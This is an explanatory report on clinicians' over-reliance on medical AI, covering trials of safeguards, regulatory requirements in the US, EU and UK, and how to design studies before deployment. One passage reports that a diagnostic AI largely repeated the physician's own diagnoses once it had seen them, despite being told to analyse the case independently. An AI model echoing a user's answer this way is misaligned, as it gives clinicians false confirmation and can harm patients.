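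Yan and colleagues count it as over-reliance when a physician ranks a wrong answer first. Physicians did this with 23.9% of the agentic version's wrong answers and 27.4% of the reasoning version's. The agentic version gave 205 wrong answers and the reasoning version about 245, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

The other comparison shows a much larger gap, but most of it may come from the ranking method. Physicians declined to rank 4.6% of the agentic version's right answers first, compared with 52.9% of the reasoning version's. Only one answer could come first, so if both versions gave the right diagnosis and the physician preferred the agentic one, the reasoning version's answer counted as rejected. The 52.9% is therefore not an under-reliance rate, since a physician who saw only the reasoning version's answer might well have accepted it.

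Visible steps also take time to read. Physicians rejected the agentic version's reasoning in 50 cases, in 21 of them mainly because it was circular or too long. They preferred its reasoning in 265 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that cited sources can persuade physicians to accept wrong answers too. They built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question with links to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed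 23 right answers to wrong ones.

What the physicians did when they disagreed with the system depended strongly on how they judged its sources.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician corrected the error | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

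The sources helped physicians tell good answers from bad. On questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 93% of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 66% otherwise. The remaining 7% of errors are harder to catch, because a source can support a wrong answer. For instance, the system may cite the correct guideline for a disease the patient does not have, and a physician who checked the source would find nothing wrong with it.

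Physicians would still have been wrong to ignore the sources, because when a source seemed to support the system's answer, they corrected 93 errors and gave up 15 right answers.

The experiment does not show that the citations caused these changes, because no group of physicians received the same answers without citations. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have judged its sources more generously. To measure the effect of citations, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to see the same answers with or without them.

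### Withholding predictions

In selective prediction, the software withholds a doubtful prediction instead of helping the clinician judge it. The clinician sees a message that no AI advice is available on that question, and so cannot follow the withheld prediction if it is wrong. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that the clinician then decides as if there were no AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The study recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs no longer work properly. The patients in the written cases could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them, or none. Each disease has its own treatment (antibiotics, diuretics and steroids respectively),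 so clinicians made three treatment decisions for every patient.

Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. One group of clinicians saw every score. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong score with the message "the model defers to you". They also withheld some correct scores (about 11% of all the withheld scores) because a real device would sometimes withhold good advice.

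The figures below cover only the decisions for which the researchers had marked the AI's score as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong scores. The rise from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Clinicians' diagnoses followed the same pattern. Missing a treatment can be the worse mistake in these patients because untreated pneumonia may kill someone who would have survived a few unnecessary doses of a diuretic.

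Clinicians may have taken a withheld score to mean that the disease was absent. Just before the first case with AI, everyone in that group had to confirm that a withheld score did not indicate whether the disease was present or absent, but Jabbour and colleagues could not be certain that everyone had fully understood this. They also suggest that the scores on the screen drew attention away from the missing one. For example, if the AI gave a high score for heart failure and withheld the score for pneumonia, a clinician might treat only the heart failure.

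Experience with decision support tools might reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one at work, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. However, the researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be doctors.

All the clinicians treated their unaided patients first, so tiredness could explain some of the later errors, but not the difference between the two AI groups, because both worked through the cases in the same way.

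The experiment gives selective prediction an advantage that no real device would have, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. A device has to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would show some confident errors and withhold many more right answers.

The invented example of 1,000 cases from earlier can be used to roughly estimate the effect of withholding outputs. Clinicians alone were right 80% of the time. With AI, they corrected 60% of their errors when the AI was right and abandoned 40% of their correct answers when it was wrong. At those rates, withholding 100 wrong outputs would save 32 correct answers, and withholding 100 right outputs would prevent 12 corrections. Withholding outputs would therefore do more good than harm if more than about 27% of those withheld were wrong.

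That calculation assumes that clinicians respond to a withheld output as if there were no AI. In the experiment, their accuracy was seven points lower when scores were withheld than when there was no AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. If withholding outputs had the same effect in the invented example, it would do more good than harm only if at least 43% of the withheld outputs were wrong.

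### Training

Training should teach clinicians what kinds of mistakes an AI makes and how to check for them. It could reduce over-reliance without any change to the software, and a hospital could use it with every product it buys.

The best-known evidence comes from a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The others received the original recommendations.

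| | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The 14-point fall is an average over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, scores on the three with errors fell by about 28 points.

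Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation because all 60 participants had training in AI.

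There was no group without AI either, so the 14 points include both the harm from wrong advice and the lost benefit of correct advice, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) raise a different objection, that wrong advice from a person also harms a doctor's reasoning. If a senior colleague had written the same three wrong recommendations, the doctors might have followed them just as readily. The trial would then show that doctors are vulnerable to bad advice in general, and the term "automation bias" would be misleading.

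A control arm like the one described earlier would settle this. Physicians in that arm would receive the same recommendations, including the errors, attributed to an experienced colleague. If scores fell further when the recommendations were labeled as AI, the difference would measure automation bias. There is some reason to expect the objection to hold up, since second readers in the breast screening study overruled wrong first opinions more often when they came from AI than from a person.

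Patients suffer from a wrong diagnosis whoever suggested it, so it makes little difference to them whether doctors defer to all advice or specifically to software. The distinction does matter for training. Doctors need practice in defending their own judgement against anyone if they defer to all advice, but they need to learn how software fails if they defer specifically to it.

The content of training may matter more than its length. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then worked with a chatbot in a web application built for the exercise. A hospital could adapt this by letting staff practise on cases where its own device is known to fail. A radiologist would not learn from a general course on language models that a particular product misses fractures in children.

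Training could also make clinicians too suspicious of AI advice. The Pakistani trial does not report how often physicians rejected correct advice, and it had no untrained group, so it could not show whether training changed that rate.

### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows clinicians which recommendations deserve more scrutiny. A doctor with 40 recommendations to review cannot check them all thoroughly, but might check the six marked with a red light for low confidence. The signal should reduce over-reliance on the doubtful recommendations and under-reliance on the others.

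The follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), tested this with 72 physicians who had at least ten hours of training in language models. Each physician evaluated six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore, as in the earlier trial. The researchers put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

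Half the trial's design was the same as before, but both groups received the errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, which should give physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right. They also saw a rating for the particular case, shown as a percentage and a red, orange or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

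Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result for any safeguard described here because it comes from a randomised comparison in which the AI made serious errors. However, the confidence interval is wide, so the true gain could range from barely noticeable to very large.

The overall score combines the three cases with errors and the three without, so it does not separate over-reliance from under-reliance. Physicians may have followed fewer errors because of the red lights, or used more good advice because of the green lights. If the whole gain came from the cases with errors, the gain in those cases would be about 15 points. The trial also does not show which of the two additions helped, because physicians saw both or neither.

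The size of the gain may depend on the errors being artificial. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other models to produce the same errors. In ordinary use, language models may make the same mistakes because they are trained on similar material. All of them might misdiagnose an unusual form of a common disease, for example, and the doctor would see a green light next to the wrong diagnosis. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues abandoned most of their correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one, and a misleading green light might have a similar effect.

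Red lights would also be less informative in ordinary use. Suppose a signal gives a red light to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half the answers are wrong, as in this trial, nine out of ten red lights mark wrong answers. If only 5% are wrong, the signal gives red lights to 45 wrong answers and 95 right ones in every 1,000, so about two out of three red lights are false alarms. Doctors might learn to ignore them, as they do with other alerts that are usually wrong.

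Each rating also requires three more models to assess the case, which takes computing time. The doctor then has to spend time checking every answer that gets a red light, including the correct ones.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The last safeguard is to have the clinician record a judgement before the software displays its answer, as with a second reader. This should reduce anchoring, because the clinician already has an answer to compare with the AI's, but it requires a full unaided assessment of every case.

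*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in 70 US physicians, nearly all specialists or trainees in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up as a diagnostic partner. In one group, the AI suggested diagnoses and next steps before the physician answered. In the other, physicians answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then gave the AI the case and their answers.

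In both groups, the AI could produce a table that showed where its assessment matched the physician's and where it differed, and listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Physicians could then question the AI before finalising their answers.

| | AI first (27 physicians) | AI second (43 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

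Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources alone. That score comes from the group who answered first and then consulted the AI, so some of their later improvement may have come from thinking about the case again.

Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Asking physicians for their own judgement first may therefore have reduced the benefit of a good AI.

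The AI-second group also took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. But six physicians in that group had not followed the instructions, and when they were excluded, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. That delay matters little in six written cases, but it would add about an hour to a day with 40 patients.

The trial provides much less evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored 87%, so physicians had few chances to follow wrong advice. An order of consultation that looks slightly worse with an accurate AI could still be safer with a less accurate one. When physicians consulted the AI second, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The declines show that AI advice can do harm even after the clinician has made an independent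 judgement.

Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem that this order can create. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers and in 3% when it had not. The AI seems to have copied or favoured the physician's diagnoses, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. A physician may then mistake the repeated diagnosis for confirmation. Software could avoid this by completing its analysis before it receives the physician's answer and displaying the result afterwards.

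The experiment by Xu and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because they randomly assigned when primary care doctors saw the AI's output, and the AI was wrong in about one case in five. Some doctors diagnosed each photograph before seeing the output. Others saw the photograph and output together, then reconsidered their answer after the output disappeared. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ detectably.

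However, the researchers also counted doctors who were right only when the AI was right, and called them fully deferential. Among doctors given written explanations, the fully deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI output came first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes the order as a weak point in physicians' resistance to AI errors.

That description is based on very few doctors. The 153 doctors were divided between four displays and two orders, which leaves about 19 in each group, so a difference of 19 points is three or four people. It was also the largest difference among the four displays. "Fully deferential" is a poor label too, because doctors working alone are right in 11.5% of cases. If the AI's errors fell on cases of ordinary difficulty, roughly three out of four doctors would have got all of them wrong without any AI.

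The second look may also have protected the doctors who saw the output first, because they had to reconsider each diagnosis with the AI's answer hidden. Few products would require this step. If the answer had stayed on the screen, accuracy might have differed between the two orders.

The small veterinary experiment described earlier had similar results. Radiologists who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. So far, making an independent judgement first appears to make clinicians rely less on the AI in general, but there is no good evidence that it helps them tell right output from wrong. This is consistent with the pooled finding that teams gained more when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together.

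A hospital might still have clinicians record a judgement before seeing the AI's output if the device often errs or the disease is dangerous to miss. This may also help a radiologist in court, since the mock jurors described earlier were less critical of one who had read the scan first.

The following table lists the effect of each safeguard on clinicians' reliance. A dash means that none of the results above measures the effect.

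| Safeguard | Population | Task | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 457 clinicians | Diagnosing hospital patients | Barely any | — | — |
| Explanations | 76 dermatologists | Diagnosing melanoma | Not separated; balanced accuracy 2.8 points higher | Not separated | — |
| Explanations | 153 primary care doctors | Diagnosing skin conditions | No detectable effect, but the task left little room for one | Possibly smaller gains with written explanations | — |
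| Visible tools and steps | 3 physicians | Ranking AI answers | Ranked 23.9% of wrong answers first, against 27.4% without tools | Unclear, because only one answer could rank first | Some reasoning was slow to read |
| Cited sources | 46 dermatology physicians | Answering multiple-choice questions | Abandoned 65% of right answers when a source seemed to support the AI's error, 8% when none did | Kept 23% of errors when a source seemed to support the AI's right answer, 66% when none did | — |
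| Withholding predictions | 259 clinicians | Treating respiratory failure | Unneeded treatments fell from 55% to 41%; missed treatments stayed at about 41% | — | — |
| Training | 44 trained physicians | Diagnosing written cases | Unknown, because there was no untrained group | Unknown | 20 hours per physician |
| Confidence signals | 72 trained physicians | Diagnosing written cases | Not separated; overall score 7.6 points higher | Not separated | — |
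| Own judgement first | 70 physicians | Diagnosing written cases | — | Possibly worse: 8.9 points lower on final diagnosis and next steps | 57 seconds per case, or 92 among those who followed instructions |
| Own judgement first | 153 primary care doctors | Diagnosing skin conditions | Possibly less deference with written explanations, based on very few doctors | No detectable difference in final accuracy | — |

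## What regulators ask manufacturers to test

In the US, the EU and the UK, manufacturers have to show that an AI medical device is safe for its intended use. For some types of device, they also have to show what clinicians decide when using it. Much of what regulators have published about this is advice, drafts or plans.

### How a device can pass two tests and fail patients

An accuracy test compares the software's output with the correct answers, usually on stored cases and with no clinician involved. Human factors validation checks whether the intended users can operate the finished device without mistakes that could cause serious harm. A team test compares the decisions clinicians make with the device to those made without it.

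Suppose a company makes software that marks suspected wrist fractures on X-rays for emergency doctors. The company has 1,000 stored X-rays, 200 of which show a fracture.

| Test | Who takes part | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The software alone | Finds 180 of 200 fractures and clears 720 of 800 healthy wrists | Pass |
| Human factors validation | 15 emergency doctors | All 15 open the right image, find the marks and explain that an unmarked X-ray can still show a fracture | Pass |
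| Team decisions | A larger group of emergency doctors | On average, doctors find 170 fractures without the software and 164 with it | Fail |

With the software, doctors find 160 of the 180 fractures it marks, up from 154 without it. But they find only 4 of the 20 it misses, down from 16, because they have started to skim unmarked X-rays. They also dismiss most of the marks on fractures they would otherwise miss, because 80 of the 260 marked X-rays show healthy wrists. Overall, doctors miss six more fractures per 1,000 X-rays with the device than without it, yet the company could truthfully advertise 90% sensitivity and a faultless usability test.

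The usability test did not reveal the problem because the doctors understood the device. They knew that it could miss a fracture, but this did not make them search unmarked images carefully. The company might have noticed if it had included X-rays that the software gets wrong in the test and recorded each doctor's diagnosis. Human factors validation therefore reveals more or less about reliance depending on which tasks the manufacturer chooses.

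### United States

The FDA's main guidance on usability is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, which it finalised in 2016. The agency recommends that manufacturers identify critical tasks, those where a mistake could seriously harm someone, and watch representative users perform them under realistic conditions. The usual minimum is 15 participants from each user group, so a device for both radiologists and emergency doctors would normally need at least 15 of each.

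Fifteen participants is a suitable number for finding faults in an interface. In research that the FDA cites, groups of 15 people found at least 90% of the known problems in a piece of software, and 97% on average. But 15 is far too few to estimate how often something goes wrong. If none of 15 doctors makes a particular mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices goes further. According to *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026), its main recommendations on users are that manufacturers include over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias in their risk analysis, and test whether users can tell when to apply the output and when to question or override it. For a sepsis tool, that includes checking whether clinicians understand what triggered an alert and how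 confident the AI is in it.

According to Henry and Forton, the draft also says manufacturers might in some cases need to compare the human-AI team with a person using a similar device that has no AI. That comparison would reveal the problem with the fracture software, because doctors find more fractures with an ordinary X-ray viewer than with the software. But "in some cases" leaves a lot of room for negotiation, and the document was still a draft when Henry and Forton described it in February 2026.

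Some manufacturers already have to run team tests. A US regulation from 2020 requires makers of software that marks suspected abnormalities on medical images to show that it improves readers' performance. A similar regulation covers software that both detects and helps diagnose abnormalities, so the fracture device would probably fail to meet US requirements. A separate regulation for triage software concerns how effectively it prioritises cases.

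Even a required reader study can miss over-reliance if the manufacturer reports only the overall improvement, because that figure can hide new errors the AI caused. A regulator would learn of those errors only by asking for separate results on cases where the AI's output was wrong.

The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, affects which products the agency reviews. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the legal exemption described earlier. To qualify, other software must be meant to let health professionals check each recommendation for themselves and not rely primarily on it. This condition concerns what the software is intended to allow, so a company can meet it without measuring whether busy doctors open the supporting evidence. Doctors who do open it can still accept the AI's errors, as some physicians did in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues.

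In two other documents, the FDA only asks questions. In September 2025 it requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use, including how users interact with them. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency expects from manufacturers. Its comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

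According to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the discussion paper suggests that the FDA may evaluate these devices somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors. A manufacturer would first run benchmark tests on the device and then confirm its performance clinically. The FDA would evaluate the final product as users see it, rather than the underlying language model alone. The discussion paper also warns that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual method of testing a representative sample to be practical.

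Testing the final product is better than testing the underlying language model, because a warning or a confusing layout can change what users do. But a company could test the final product thoroughly without recording any clinicians' decisions. The FDA has yet to settle the details that determine whether the clinical stage would record them.

Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper also raises the possibility of stricter controls on tools for patients, who are less able than clinicians to recognise errors. Clinicians probably are better at this, but the experiments described earlier show that they still miss many errors, so a manufacturer should not treat a clinician's presence as proof of safety.

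| FDA document | Status | Binding on manufacturers? |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors guidance (2016) | Final | No |
| Guidance on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) | Draft as of February 2026 | No |
| Request for comment on real-world performance (September 2025) | Consultation, now closed | No |
| Decision support guidance (January 2026) | Final | No, but the law it interprets is binding |
| Discussion paper on generative AI (August 2026) | Consultation, now closed | No |

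FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that tests a device with five doctors instead of 15 can expect the agency to ask why, and the agency can refuse to authorise the device if the evidence is inadequate. Manufacturers are also legally required to validate that a finished device meets its users' needs, though they have some freedom in how they do so.

### European Union

The European Union (2024) names automation bias in its AI Act. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much, particularly when the system gives recommendations and a person makes the decision.

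Awareness is a weak standard. The 15 doctors who tested the fracture software knew it could miss fractures, but similar doctors still overlooked them. Article 14 sets no maximum rate of over-reliance and does not specify a team test. A cautious manufacturer might run one to support its claim of effective oversight, while another might rely on a warning in the instructions.

Technical standards could make the duty more precise, but *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), a paper from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, describes work on the AI standards as slower and more complex than expected. Manufacturers did not know how the new standards would fit with those they already follow.

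The AI Act applies on top of device law. An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to check it before sale. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The notified body is supposed to check both sets of requirements in one procedure, so the manufacturer does not need two approvals.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but the EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments postpone that to 2 August 2028. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. If that proposal became law unchanged, Article 14 might apply to device makers only through later rules, or not at all.

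The Act's provisions on AI literacy have applied since February 2025. As amended by the European Union, they require companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. A hospital could therefore comply by running a course without checking afterwards whether its doctors can spot the device's errors.

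Existing device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error as far as possible, taking account of users' training and where they work, and to support their safety and performance claims with clinical evidence. These rules don't specify a team test for AI, but a notified body could reasonably ask for one under them, especially if the manufacturer claims that a clinician will catch the software's mistakes.

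### United Kingdom

The MHRA set up an independent advisory body in September 2025 to recommend how the UK should regulate AI in healthcare. This body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), one recommendation is that the MHRA should give manufacturers guidance on including human factors when they develop, design and test AI devices. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety problems in England, welcomed this recommendation.

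The Commission also recommended staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions. The manufacturer would receive fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe and effective in practice. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the first users might be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls and a duty to collect evidence.

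The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the MHRA plans to develop guidance on usability and human factors, with most of that work in 2027. The MHRA has committed only to exploring possible pathways for staged authorisation. It will publish a detailed timetable by spring 2027.

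By the same deadline, the MHRA will consult on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them by risk. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government will then change the definitions and classification rules through secondary legislation. These changes could affect team testing as much as the human factors guidance will. HTN reports that many manufacturers currently place their AI products in Class I, the lowest risk class, and declare their own compliance. A manufacturer can easily ignore a recommendation to test with clinicians if nobody outside the company examines the evidence before sale.

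These rules will still not cover software intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters, or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA has confirmed that such software is not a medical device under the current framework. Hospitals that buy it have to decide for themselves whether clinicians check its output well enough.

### How often manufacturers test devices with clinicians

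Public records suggest that few authorised devices have gone through prospective testing, in which researchers collect new data as the device is used. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 126 devices described only retrospective studies, which use data hospitals have already collected. Lunde's more recent search, described earlier, linked 34 of 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials.

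The share of devices that manufacturers properly tested with their intended users is unknown, and neither figure measures it. A retrospective reader study can involve dozens of radiologists, and a prospective trial can measure the software's accuracy without recording what doctors decided. Manufacturers may also submit usability tests to the FDA that the public summary barely mentions.

The FDA could require each public summary to state whether clinicians used the device in testing, how many and what kind took part, and how they performed when the device's output was wrong. Manufacturers that have done such testing already have this information, so publishing it would take little extra work. A hospital could then see, for example, that a device it wanted for emergency doctors had been tested only with specialist radiologists.

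### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

Manufacturers often rely on clinicians as a safety measure. If a company assumes in its risk analysis that doctors will catch the software's mistakes, their checking protects patients in the same way as an alarm or an automatic shut-off. The company would have to show that an alarm sounds when it should, so it should also have to show how often doctors catch the mistakes.

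Before release, researchers can also test how often clinicians notice software errors by including known errors in a set of stored cases. This is harder to learn in ordinary care, where planting errors would be unethical and natural errors can go unrecorded. If the fracture software were already on sale, a hospital would learn of a missed fracture only if the patient came back, someone took another X-ray, and staff connected the two visits.

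Manufacturers object to the cost of testing, which varies greatly with the kind of test. In the Taiwanese experiment described earlier, 18 readers each read 125 X-rays twice. Those 4,500 readings would take 75 hours at a minute each. Recruitment, reliable reference diagnoses and analysis would add a good deal to the cost, but a company that can afford to develop a medical device can probably afford a study of that size. A trial of patient outcomes is far more expensive, and it would be unreasonable to demand one for every device. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients without establishing a benefit.

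A stronger objection is that team tests can delay useful devices. In the invented example with 1,000 cases, AI helped clinicians give 76 more right answers. If a team test delayed that device for six months at a hospital with 1,000 such cases a month, clinicians would give about 456 fewer right answers. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, also argues that slow approval can push clinicians and patients towards unregulated alternatives. That is plausible because many doctors already use AI at work, and a chatbot on a doctor's phone has usually had no team test for the task either.

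But the harm from delay depends on whether the device helps. Delaying the fracture software by six months would spare patients at the same hospital 36 missed fractures. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a device helps, so the argument against delay is weakest for products that nobody has tested with clinicians.

Regulators also have limited capacity. DIGITALEUROPE warns that notified bodies are already under strain and that extra AI requirements could lengthen delays. The European Union acknowledges in the recitals to its amendments that complying with the AI Act has been more burdensome than it expected. If the results of a two-month reader study waited a year for assessment, hiring more assessors would do more good than dropping the study.

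People who answered the MHRA's call for evidence were unhappy with the current system for opposite reasons. HTN reports that 61% thought the clinical evidence requirements were insufficient and 65% wanted more monitoring after release. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that two-thirds of industry respondents said the framework restricts innovation. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not represent clinicians or companies in general. Both complaints could be justified if regulators ask for too much paperwork and too little evidence about how devices are used.

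Supporters of monitoring point out that a test before release shows only how clinicians behave at that time. Their habits and the software may change over months, and a hospital may use the device differently from the test site. The MHRA says its AI Airlock pilot also identified a need to watch for over-reliance after release. These are good reasons to monitor devices, but testing before release is still necessary. Without a baseline, a hospital that finds doctors accepting 50% of wrong outputs after a year cannot tell whether their checking has declined or was always that poor.

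Monitoring also moves work from manufacturers to hospitals. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* predicts that the Commission's approach will increase the burden on organisations that adopt AI, which would have to collect performance data and respond to it. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, said in the MHRA announcement that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to do this. A large teaching hospital might manage, but a small clinic with one part-time IT manager probably could not, and the manufacturer might not hear about errors there.

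Staged authorisation could combine the two approaches, provided that the early stage produces evidence about doctors' decisions. If the first hospitals record only the software's accuracy, they will not learn how doctors respond to its errors. They would learn more by filling in the decision table described earlier for a sample of cases. A manufacturer should still run a reader study first if a missed error could kill or disable someone, because even a doctor's close supervisor may overlook the same error.

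Software updates raise the same problem. The MHRA plans to publish draft guidance by December 2026 on predetermined change control plans, according to Burges Salmon. In such a plan, a manufacturer defines in advance how it may change the software while remaining under regulatory oversight. The plan could require a new team test whenever an update changes the types of error the software makes or how it displays its output, but requiring one for every minor update would be excessive.

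## Designing studies before deployment

Manufacturers need a sequence of studies to show that clinicians will use an AI device safely, because no single study can. Researchers can include as many AI errors as they like in a reader study, but no patient's care depends on the result. A live study involves real patients, but a good device will make few errors during it. Patients should depend on the device only after clinicians have shown in earlier studies that they catch enough of its mistakes.

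### Five steps, and when to stop

| Step | Question | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of likely use errors | How could users misread, over-trust or ignore the output, and how much harm would follow? | A likely error could kill or disable someone, and nothing would prevent or reveal it |
| Reader study with known AI errors | How often do clinicians accept wrong output and reject correct output? | Clinicians make more serious errors with the device than without it |
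| Realistic simulation | Do clinicians still catch errors when colleagues and other work interrupt them? | Clinicians skip the check that the manufacturer is relying on |
| Shadow deployment | Does the device work on a hospital's live data, and how often is it wrong there? | The device makes more errors, or different ones, than in the reader study |
| Small supervised live study | What do clinicians do with the output when it affects patients? | The device contributes to serious harm, or clinicians accept far more errors than the reader study predicted |

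The manufacturer should set the numbers for the last column before each step begins, because people who have spent years building a device can find reasons to accept almost any result once they have seen it.

First, engineers and clinicians go through each step of using the device and list what could go wrong. With chest X-ray software, a doctor might take "no findings" as proof that the lungs are clear, open the software's result before looking at the image, or use an adult product on a child. This list determines what the later studies test. If the team worries most about hurried doctors trusting an all-clear, the reader study needs a time limit and cases where the AI missed a finding.

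A 2026 guide by Rebecca Mathias and colleagues may help with designing studies before deployment. EKFZ for Digital Health, the German research centre that led the work, says the guide covers seven risks in how people use AI devices, and that approval rules only partly address these risks. But the researchers have not yet tested their recommendations in pilot projects, according to TU Dresden (2026).

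Researchers in many fields have skipped the second step. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions* reviews software for assessing growths beneath the lining of the gut. None of the studies it covers was designed to test whether a wrong AI recommendation could lead a doctor to change a correct reading.

Simulations are better for studying how clinicians make mistakes than for measuring how often they make them, because each case takes a long time. In the intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues, each case took about seven minutes, so each doctor saw only six patients and two unsafe recommendations. A reader study could give the same doctor ten wrong outputs in an afternoon, but researchers could not use it to observe what happens when a nurse disagrees.

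### What shadow deployment can and cannot test

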